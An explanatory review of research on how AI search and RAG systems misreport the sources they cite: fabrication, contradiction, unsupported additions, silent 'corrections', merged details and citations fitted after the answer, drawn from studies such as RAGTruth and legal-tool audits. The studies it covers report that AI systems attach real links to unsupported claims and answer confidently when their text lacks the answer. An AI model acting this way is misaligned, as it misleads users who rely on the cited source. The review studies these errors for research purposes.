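# When AI systems misreport their sources: what is known about the errors and whether they harm users as much as fabrication

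## What it means for an AI system to misreport a source

Chatbots and AI search tools often answer from text they are given, such as web pages from a search, a contract the user has uploaded, or a company's help pages. These tools use large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting likely next words. An LLM that relies only on its training can produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Including source text in the prompt makes hallucinations rarer, but it also allows a different error, in which the answer cites a real document and misreports its contents.

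In March 2024, Feldman, Foulds and Pan wrote in *RAGged Edges* that errors of this kind "remain underexplored". They added that it was an open question whether these errors harm user experience and model reliability as much as hallucinations do. In their experiment, academics checked a chatbot's answers about their own CVs. The researchers counted the errors but did not compare the harm they do.

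The question has three parts: what errors models make with the text in their prompts; how those errors affect users, who may not notice them and may act on them; and how they affect reliability, meaning how far anyone can depend on the system's answers. Harm to users and loss of reliability don't always go together. An error that every reader catches misleads nobody, even though it makes the system less reliable. Serious damage may also come from an error that no reader catches but that is too rare to change a reliability score much.

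### How the source text reaches the model

Context prompting means putting source text into a model's prompt so that it answers from that text. Someone who pastes in a report and asks for a summary does this by hand. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates it by using a search step to choose the text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) combined a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it stored during training, with a searchable index of Wikipedia.

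Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, liken the change to moving from a closed-book to an open-book setting. Asked for the year of an obscure court case, a model without RAG may produce a realistic-looking year from its training. A RAG system first looks the case up in a database and hands the model the record. Most such systems work roughly like this, and each step has its own way of failing:

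1. The user types a query. It may rest on a false premise.
2. The system searches a collection of documents, by keyword or by comparing numerical representations of meaning called embeddings. It may return a passage that is irrelevant, out of date or simply wrong, or miss the one that matters.
3. The system copies the best-ranked passages into the prompt, next to the query. If it has cut a document in an awkward place, the sentence that qualifies a claim may be missing.
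4. The model writes an answer. Its parametric knowledge is still at work, so it can alter what is in the passages or add to it.
5. The system attaches citations, and a link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it.

A failure in the second or third step leaves the model with poor material. A better search engine will not fix a failure in the fourth or fifth step, where the model mishandles good material. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes that a model may ignore, distort or overgeneralise from relevant evidence even when it is in the prompt. Feldman and colleagues saw both problems. They thought that much of the difficulty came from the quality of the search results, and warned that models can also add their own biases.

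One exchange with Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, contains both failures. Magesh and colleagues asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the names were similar. The answer credited the opinion to Wilgarten, then suggested in the next sentence that a Judge Ellis had written it. A Judge Brinkema actually wrote it. A better search would not have returned the case, and a more faithful answer would have made clear that the case had nothing to do with Wilgarten.

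### Fabrication, misrepresentation and unsupported additions

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose the search step returns this passage from a local newspaper:

> Norby library lent 48,000 books in 2023, up from 40,000 the year before. Staff credit the longer opening hours, which began in March.

Fabrication means inventing a source, or stating made-up content not based on any source. A system that cites the "2024 Norby Reading Survey", which does not exist, has fabricated a source.

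An AI system misrepresents a source when it cites a real source but states or implies that it supports something it does not. For example, an answer might say "The newspaper found that longer opening hours raised lending" when the newspaper reported only that staff believed this.

The most direct way to misrepresent a source is to contradict it, by making a claim that cannot be true if the source is correct. For example, an AI system might write "Lending fell in 2023" and link to an article reporting that lending rose that year.

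An unsupported addition is a detail credited to a real source that does not contain it. For example, a model might write "Norby library, which opened in 1962, lent 48,000 books in 2023", again with the link, when the article gives no opening date. The model may have supplied the correct date from its training or a plausible wrong one, and a reader who trusts the link cannot tell which.

An AI system can misrepresent a source without writing a false sentence. *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) argues that health answers drawn from trusted websites tend to present facts without their context and leave out critical sources. Such an answer can misinform a patient even if each sentence matches its source.

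### Grounded and accurate are different things

A statement is grounded if the source given or cited supports it, whether or not the source is right. It is accurate if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Suppose that Norby library really did open in 1962, and that the newspaper got the month wrong, because the longer hours began in May. All four combinations then occur:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
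|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "The library lent 48,000 books in 2023." The article contains this, and it is true. | "The longer hours began in March." The article contains this, and the article is wrong. |
| **Not grounded** | "The library opened in 1962." True, but the article does not support it. | "Lending fell in 2023." False, and the article shows a rise. |

Real cases fit these cells less neatly. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, repeated as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats this as an AI hallucination. The claim was in the source, so on a literal reading it was grounded and false. One could equally call it a misrepresentation, since the story was satire and not meant to be believed.

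Magesh and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a true statement with the wrong source: the US Constitution protects the right to same-sex marriage, with *Miranda v. Arizona* as the citation. The law is correct, but the case to cite is *Obergefell v. Hodges*. They call such an answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination. They also found that Westlaw's research tool had described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules to support a legal claim that is itself unlikely to be true.

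Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists usually do. If the search step returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports that case faithfully, a computer scientist would normally call the answer grounded. Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded, because a lawyer cannot rely on it. Their error rates therefore include errors in search as well as in reading.

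### The older research terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on automatic summaries, before chatbots were common. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds material a reader could not infer from it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A summary beginning "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" was an intrinsic hallucination, because the name and the office come from the article but the claim that Khan had held the office does not. Renaming the candidate "Nigel" and dating the election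 to 2016 were both extrinsic hallucinations, although the date is correct.

They also separated faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. These terms are close to "grounded" and "accurate", and their meanings have stayed fairly stable, while those of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "intrinsic" only for output that contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" for output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Under these definitions the summary about Khan becomes extrinsic, because the article doesn't confirm or contradict that he had been mayor. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) changed the definitions again. It uses "intrinsic" for output that conflicts with the input or isn't supported by it, and "extrinsic" for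 output that is inconsistent with the training data, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", *HalluLens* classifies the answer as an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

Applied to the Norby answers, the three schemes give different results:

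| Answer, with a link to the article | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lending fell in 2023" (contradiction) | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "The newspaper found that longer hours raised lending" (misrepresentation, no contradiction) | intrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |
| "The library opened in 1962" (unsupported addition) | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |

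The word "hallucination" also has no fixed meaning. Feldman and colleagues used it for plausible but false information. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which depart from facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt. Companies have used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim Magesh and colleagues found defensible only in the sense that the links led to real documents. They objected that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard.

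If "hallucination" includes misrepresentation, the 2024 question of whether misrepresentation is as harmful as hallucination compares a thing with a category that contains it. The sensible comparison is between misrepresentation and fabrication.

### The disputed middle case

Nobody defends contradictions or invented sources. The unsupported addition is where researchers disagree, and there is a reasonable case on each side.

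Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that are true and improve a summary. Human writers often add material: 76.9% of the BBC journalists' own summaries contained something that the annotators could not find support for in the article. Accepting true additions raised the share of the best system's summaries that counted as acceptable from 26.9% to 34.7%. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong, which is a reason for caution. The systems tested are long obsolete, so their percentages are no guide to current models, but a model's score still depends on whether true additions are accepted.

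*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a strict standard, counting unsupported details as hallucinations even when they may well be true, because models often get such details wrong and RAG applications usually instruct them not to add unsupported facts. Annotators marked each faulty stretch of text in 17,790 answers from six models as either a conflict with the source or "baseless" information. In one conflict, the source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, and the answer gave 20 to 32. In a typical baseless detail, a restaurant review praised an "amazing happy hour", and the model wrote that happy hour ran daily from 4 to 7 pm. An annotation reproduced in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) shows how fine the judgement can be. The answer said that sesame milk is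 made by grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing in liquid. The annotator wrote that this "might be correct" but marked it because the passages did not give the method.

Niu and colleagues separately tagged additions that might be true. These made up 13.5% of all the marked stretches of text, and about 29% of those in question answering. Anyone who doesn't count such additions as errors can subtract them.

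A rule that ignored additions altogether would change far more. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) breaks down faulty text from RAGTruth by type, measured in characters. Baseless information makes up about 93% of it in question answering and 66% in summaries, and conflicts make up the rest.

A stricter rule raises the error count even when the models' answers stay the same. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a stricter relabelling of the same collection, which marked 3,540 more stretches of text as faulty and found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had passed as clean. More than half of the new stretches were either generalisations that went beyond the source or inferences stated as fact.

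The measured rate of misreporting depends on whether it includes claims that the cited source doesn't address. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the summaries they collected into 98,020 individually checkable claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found that 4.1% of the claims conflicted with the cited pages. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the page text the researchers could retrieve, though their software may have missed the relevant text in some cases. Including these unaddressed claims raises the misreporting rate from 4.1% to 11.1%.

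## Why a model misreports text it has been given

A model can misreport a source for several reasons. It may rely on what it learned in training instead of the text. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model may supply one anyway. It may mix up details or drop a qualification. It may also write the answer first and then find a passage to cite. The cause is rarely clear from a wrong answer alone, so researchers change one thing at a time, such as a fact in the passage, and check whether the answer changes.

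### Stored knowledge overrides the text

In a knowledge-conflict experiment, researchers alter a fact in a passage and check which version the model gives. Suppose the altered passage says that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, when the real director was Gus Trikonis. A model that answers "David Nutter" has followed the passage, and one that answers "Gus Trikonis" has used its parametric knowledge. If the user asked what the passage says, the second answer misreports it, even though it is true.

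Early experiments gave conflicting results on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent, newly written passages, which models followed about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the difference lies in the passages. After a name swap, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, so the new one looks out of place, while a newly written passage has no such mismatch.

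Jeripity Venkata then gave five models a single false sentence with each of 450 questions. The table shows how often each model repeated the false answer. The last two columns come from a follow-up with 100 questions.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
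| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

These models usually follow the text, and the instruction has a larger effect than anything else in the experiment. They fail to follow the text mainly when they have already committed to an answer, and more often when the fact is well known. When Claude had already committed to an answer, it switched to the false one for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 72% of the most popular ones, judged by Wikipedia page views.

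Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *RAG-Stress*. They edited one statement in a longer passage and tested 15 systems, counting only questions that a system could answer correctly without any text. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 gave the edited answer about 20% of the time when told to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and about 8% of the time when allowed to rely on prior knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the edited answer 13–19% of the time under the first instruction and 3–8% under the second, depending on where the edit was in the passage.

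The other 80% of GPT-5.6's answers were not necessarily overrides, since a model can also hedge or name something else. Even so, 20% is far below 98%. I think both the passages and the questions contributed to this gap. An edited passage may still contain clues to the original answer, and Zhou and colleagues kept only facts that the models already had right. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

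Models may be especially likely to misreport passages about facts that change over time or that people dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that this kind of fact was the most consistent sign that a model would not follow a passage, more consistent than the fact's popularity. These are often the facts for which a user most needs an up-to-date document. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but mostly used stable facts, such as who directed a film.

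Sometimes a model silently corrects its source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, call this "harmful factuality hallucination". In their example, a student's work describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a user asks for a summary of it. The summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so a teacher who read only the summary would not learn that the student had made a mistake.

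Li and colleagues replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. They counted a silent correction when the output contained the original name but not the replacement. In summaries, GPT-4.1 silently restored 5.9% of the names when an automatic method picked a replacement with a similar numerical representation, and 2.5% when GPT-4o picked it. These rates are low partly because summaries leave out most names. Of the names that GPT-4.1 mentioned in either form, it restored about 33% and 12% respectively.

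Larger models did this more often than smaller ones from the same family. With the automatic replacements, GPT-4o restored 5.4% of names and GPT-4o-mini 2.8%. Li and colleagues think larger models make more corrections because they have stored more facts. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which supports the idea that stored knowledge was the cause. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

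Overriding mainly produces contradictions, because the model replaces something in the text with something incompatible. It can also produce additions, if the model supplies a stored detail that the text doesn't mention. The stored information may be true, so overriding doesn't always produce fabrication. If it is false, the answer is wrong about both the world and the source.

Removing the overrides makes a model easier to mislead when the text is wrong. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, search agents that developers had trained by rewarding good results gave the edited answer to 44–52% of the trivia questions under the stricter instruction. They followed the text more often than GPT-5.6 did.

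### The text does not contain the answer

A search can return passages about the right subject that do not answer the question. The model should then decline, or make clear that its answer comes from elsewhere. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often this happens. It calls a context sufficient if a plausible answer follows from the information in it, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

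Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by whether the context was sufficient to answer them, and it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. When the context was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Adding retrieved text also made them less likely to decline overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 34% to 31%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident.

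Models often fill in missing information correctly, which makes the problem harder to see. The best models in the study answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, using stored knowledge, partial clues or lucky guesses. They also made errors when the context was sufficient.

In a newer test, *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same documents into three commercial RAG systems. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers confirmed that it was missing from the whole document store. They kept these questions as "canaries" and asked each one three times. Any answer to a canary had to come from somewhere other than the documents.

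| System and underlying model | Canary questions answered | Of those, factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (17%) | 6 |
| OpenAI, using GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22%) | 6 |
| Google, using Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98%) | 33 |

Across all 1,000 questions, the three systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97–98%. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore hide the difference between them. It also rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as declining. Do Rosario and colleagues instead gave one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus four for a wrong answer. Under that rule, a system should answer only if its answer is at least 80% likely to be correct. Google's system had the highest ordinary accuracy, but OpenAI's scored highest once wrong answers and answered canaries carried a penalty.

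The canary rates call for caution because they come from only eighteen questions and all three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose system had the lowest rate. The researchers explicitly told the OpenAI and Google systems, but not CustomGPT.ai's, to decline when the documents lacked the answer, a difference that did not favour their own product. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The large gap between Google's system and the other two is hard to explain by chance, but it may not hold for other Gemini models.

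Whether a model recognises missing evidence also depends on the material. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated rooms full of objects. For some questions, the right response was that the evidence did not settle the answer, and GPT-5.5 got only 0.1% of these wrong. However, models had trouble judging when to decline when they were given long command-line logs from software tasks.

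Incomplete text can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) found that GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly without any passages, but got 28 of those 74 wrong when given three relevant passages from Wikipedia. An automatic search had picked the passages, and some may have been incomplete, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o misread good text or relied too heavily on poor text.

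Gap-filling should produce more additions than contradictions, because the text contains nothing on the point to contradict. It also leads to plain fabrication more directly than any other cause here. When Google's system answered a canary question wrongly, it did what a model with no documents might do. If such an answer carries a link to a real page, a reader sees a misreported source instead of a made-up answer, so the difference between fabrication and misrepresentation lies partly in how the system presents the answer.

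### Details are merged or qualifiers are lost

A model may use only material from the source and still combine it wrongly. Li and colleagues give the example of a text that says a film starred Leonardo DiCaprio and that Brad Pitt won an award that year. The output says that both men starred in an award-winning film, although the text doesn't say that Pitt was in the film or that the film won an award.

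Their measurements of this kind of merging are weak evidence. The researchers looked for it only in outputs that contained both an original name and its replacement, which happened for less than 2% of altered names in the main summary tests. GPT-4.1 then rated the strength of the merging from 0 to 5, and average scores for summaries ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 across the OpenAI models. Human annotators did not check those scores, and the altered texts were unusual.

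Liu and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by presenting their simulated rooms either as a list of objects or as a map drawn with text characters. GPT-5.5 made errors on 1.1% of questions with the list and 3.1% with the map. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 15.4% and 29.0%. GPT-5.5's error rate rose to 21.3% with a third format, which combined the list and the map and added earlier observations. That format was designed to test changes over time, so length and layout alone do not explain the higher rate.

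GPT-5.5 also made more errors when it had to combine pieces of information. It erred on 5.9% of questions that required tracking something across several observations, but on only 0.4% of those that required reading something off the current scene. For Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, the two rates were almost the same, at 3.8% and 3.7%.

A simulated room is very different from a contract or a medical guideline, though, and these questions do not test whether a model drops words such as "may" or "in some patients". The stricter relabelling of RAGTruth shows that models overstate their sources, but not why. The model may overlook a qualifier or shorten the sentence too far when asked to be concise, or the RAG system may have cut off the qualifier before the model received the text. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to keep the full sentence in the prompt and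 vary only its position or layout.

Merging can contradict the source, for example when the model gives one drug's dose as another's. It can also add a relationship that the source never mentions, as in the film example. Dropping a qualifier makes a claim stronger than the source supports, but usually adds no new detail and may not strictly contradict the source. A model can make any of these errors without inventing a source or a fact.

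### The citation is fitted after the answer

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the document it cites. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from its training, then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

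In the Berlin example, the reader loses little because the cited page supports the answer. But a model that chooses citations this way may cite a page only because it contains the right words, such as a document about Berlin's nightlife that never mentions that the city is the capital.

To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, pasted each phrase into a different document, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Cohere's procedure has the model write an answer without citations before writing one with them, which may encourage this behaviour.

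Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

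The control is to run the question without the pasted words and subtract:

> effect of the pasted words = citation rate with them − citation rate without them

This matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. By design, Qwen had cited all of these before the change. Afterward it cited them somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time, so the pasted words had not raised the rate. The 55% figure for Command R+ is hard to interpret because it comes from the same kind of document without a control.

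The problem remains when the altered document is relevant but the model had not cited it, a case where the control rate is zero. Qwen moved its citation to the altered document for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on web passages from RAGTruth. These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the models differ, and Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation only if it was attached to the same claim as before. Three search agents trained from Qwen with rewards for correct answers did no better than the original, in a test that could detect a change of about seven percentage points.

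These experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from the model's memory. Qwen may have read the answer in the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the pasted words don't change where the answer comes from, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

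Another approach, used in *ProvenAI* (2026), defines a source's influence by whether removing it changes the answer or the pattern of citations. This is closer to what a user means by "source", but if two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model used both.

When a system adds a citation after writing a claim, the claim does not change. The result is typically an unsupported claim with a real link, which is closer to an addition to the source than a contradiction of it. A system that can cite only the numbered passages in its prompt cannot invent a source this way, but it can attach a real link to a fabricated claim and so make the claim look checked.

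### Measurements inside the model

Some researchers look for these causes in the model's internal calculations. An LLM processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, including the source text, while feed-forward networks are thought to hold much of what the model learned in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for each type of component.

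Their external context score measures how closely a new word relates to the source text that an attention head focused on. For each word or word fragment the model writes, they take the 10% of source words that the head gave the most weight and average their internal representations, which are lists of numbers. If *e* is that average and *x* is the representation of the new word, the score is their cosine similarity:

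> external context score = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*x*‖)

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues take the probabilities of possible next words just before and just after the network acts, then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They take a high score as a sign that the network added stored knowledge.

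Both scores were calculated for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth answers with and without marked errors. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had lower average external context scores in the answers with errors. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher parametric knowledge scores in these answers. The model had often focused on the right part of the source but lost the information as it wrote the answer.

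This correlation could have other explanations, so Sun and colleagues also altered the model directly. They added noise to the attention heads that copy information forward, and separately amplified the feed-forward networks most closely linked to errors. Both changes had a larger effect on how well the model predicted correct answers than the same changes to other components. Adjusting the components in the opposite direction made Llama models more truthful. This is good evidence that stored knowledge can override the source in these models. But the comparison put all errors in one group, so it cannot show whether contradictions and additions arise differently.

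*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines how citations arise inside models, since two identical answers can come from different processes. It uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run and checks whether the output changes. The same interventions improved citation accuracy in a more complex task with several documents, so the components they targeted seem to affect which source the model cites.

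These methods require access to a model's internal values, which outside researchers do not have for closed models such as GPT-5.6. A small open model may be able to serve as a detector instead. *InterpDetect* (2025) reports that signals from a model with 0.6 billion parameters also helped to detect errors by larger ones. This is useful in practice, but it makes the signals less convincing as an explanation of the errors. A small model's signals may predict a large model's mistakes partly because they reflect how difficult the text is, not what happened inside the large model.

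The components' roles may not be stable either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads that seemed to favour either the text or stored knowledge. Some switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore reduce errors on one kind of passage but fail on another.

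## Tests in which the model is handed the source text

When researchers put the source text in the prompt, they can rule out a poor search as the cause of a wrong answer and check every statement against the text. Such tests show most clearly how a model uses its source. Most of them don't study readers, however, so they measure how often a model misreports a text but not how much the errors harm them.

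### The CV experiment of 2024

Feldman and colleagues wanted checkers who knew the source text thoroughly, so they asked 56 academics to supply their own CVs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered questions about each person's education, work history and publications, once with the CV in the prompt and once without it. The prompts asked for numbered lists of up to ten items. The participants sorted 1,918 items into four groups:

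| | Items | Accurate | Partly accurate | Hallucinated | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV in the prompt | 1,125 | 93.95% | 1.68% | 2.04% | 2.31% |
| No CV | 793 | 7.31% | 8.44% | 55.35% | 28.87% |

Feldman and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold improvement, but the two accuracy rates in their table give a ratio of about 13. The 18 matches the ratio of the raw counts of accurate items, roughly 1,057 to 58, which is not a fair comparison because the model also produced more items when it had the CV.

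With the CV in the prompt, 68 items were still wrong in some way. About 26 of these were merely unhelpful, so fewer than 4% of the items were partly or wholly false. The errors occurred in 21 of the 168 answers, which the researchers sorted into five types:

- **Noisy context (8 answers).** The model ran on from one section of the CV into the next. Asked about one participant's education, it listed three degrees correctly and then added seven entries from the work history, apparently to reach ten items.
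- **Mismatch between question and CV (4).** One CV never mentioned the institution named in the question, for example, so the model replied that it had no such information.
- **Context-based synthesis (4).** Part of the CV was missing or garbled, and the model filled the gap.
- **Unusual formatting (4).** One CV gave the dates of each job after a long description, just before the next job. The model attached the dates to the wrong one.
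- **Incomplete context (1).** A participant had given only a DOI, a permanent link to an article, and the model could not look it up.

In the most striking case of synthesis, the model produced ten jobs for a participant whose work history was empty, from volunteer work at a counselling centre in 2006 to a current research post at Florida State University. It used the person's education and publications to make the sequence believable. Feldman and colleagues found this type of error the most worrying. If the participant marked all ten jobs as hallucinations, that one answer supplied 10 of the about 23 hallucinated items in the CV condition.

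By number of answers, though, the model misplaced real details more often than it invented new ones. In twelve answers it put true information under the wrong heading or muddled it with odd formatting, and in four it filled gaps with invented details. The other five were unhelpful or incomplete but not false. These numbers are too small to support a general ratio, and the model is long out of date.

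The experiment could not show how the errors affect readers, because the participants were the people least likely to believe a false statement about their own careers. Feldman and colleagues estimated that a similar system handling all of Google's searches could give misleading or incorrect information roughly 500 million times a day. That estimate applies the error rate for CVs to every kind of search and counts unhelpful items as misleading.

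### Conflicts and additions in RAGTruth

RAGTruth, the annotated collection from Niu and colleagues, is large enough to compare types of error. Its six models answered everyday questions from three web passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Two annotators checked each answer, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. They used four labels, which divide both conflicts and baseless information into evident and subtle cases:

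| Label | What the source contained | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people had gone to Kathmandu for treatment, most of them by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
| Subtle conflict | A law denies protection to "disparaging" trademarks | The law prohibits "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968, and the woman met the surviving members of a band at a premiere in 2006 | The couple later reconciled and attended the premiere |
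| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

The annotators found at least one error in 43% of the answers. The rate was about 30% for questions and news summaries and 69% for business descriptions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each made errors in about 14% of their answers, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, made errors in 66%. All six models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

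*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* counts faulty text in characters, and most of it is baseless information. But a conflict can be a single wrong number, while an added detail often fills a whole clause. The gap is much smaller when answers are counted instead of characters. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which tested three models, between 849 and 915 of each model's answers contained some baseless information, and between 603 and 709 contained a conflict. The two papers cover different answers, so the change of unit may not fully explain the smaller gap.

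The label "baseless information" also covers more than invention. The reconciled couple in the table has this label, but the model seems to have misread a sentence about a premiere. In the business data, an empty field meant that the information was unknown, but models often took it to mean "no". Niu and colleagues labelled these errors as baseless information too, although one could just as well say that the model misread the data. These errors account for 209 of the 354 faulty stretches of text in GPT-4's business descriptions.

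The original annotators probably overlooked many distortions too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* describes a later relabelling in which only 8% of the newly marked passages came from the model's prior knowledge, while about a quarter were numerical or logical errors. In one of these errors, the source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Errors that reuse the source's numbers are evidently easy to miss, even for paid annotators.

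### Tests in which misreading outnumbers invention

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) classified errors differently and found the opposite balance. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, they built a complete RAG system, including the search step, and traced each wrong answer to the first step that had failed. They asked it 3,108 questions in English about documents on subjects such as finance, law and medicine, and a judge model marked 832 answers as wrong. The automatic analysis attributed about two-thirds of these to how the system had divided, found or ranked the passages. In the remaining 272, the model apparently had enough of the right text and still answered incorrectly.

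Leung and colleagues classified 178 of these 272 errors as misinterpretation and 34 as fabricated content. In one misinterpretation, the question asked what sentences two defendants had received. The system correctly answered four years for one defendant, but for the other it gave only a right to appeal within 30 days instead of the correct sentence of five years in prison. In one fabrication, the system said a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, which was not in the retrieved text. The researchers put answers to unanswerable questions, and answers that relied on the model's own knowledge, into separate categories. If those ten cases are also counted as fabrications, misinterpretations still outnumber fabrications by about four to one.

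The automatic labels behind this ratio matched human labels for the type of error only 40.3% of the time. Humans checked 122 of the errors that the system attributed to the writing step, and agreed about 62. The true ratio could therefore be quite different, but fabrication would be the more common error only if the labels were heavily biased in one direction.

Improving the search did little to reduce misinterpretation. Leung and colleagues gave the model more passages and changed how the system divided documents, which cut wrong answers from 832 to 534. Misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164, and fabrications rose from 34 to 53.

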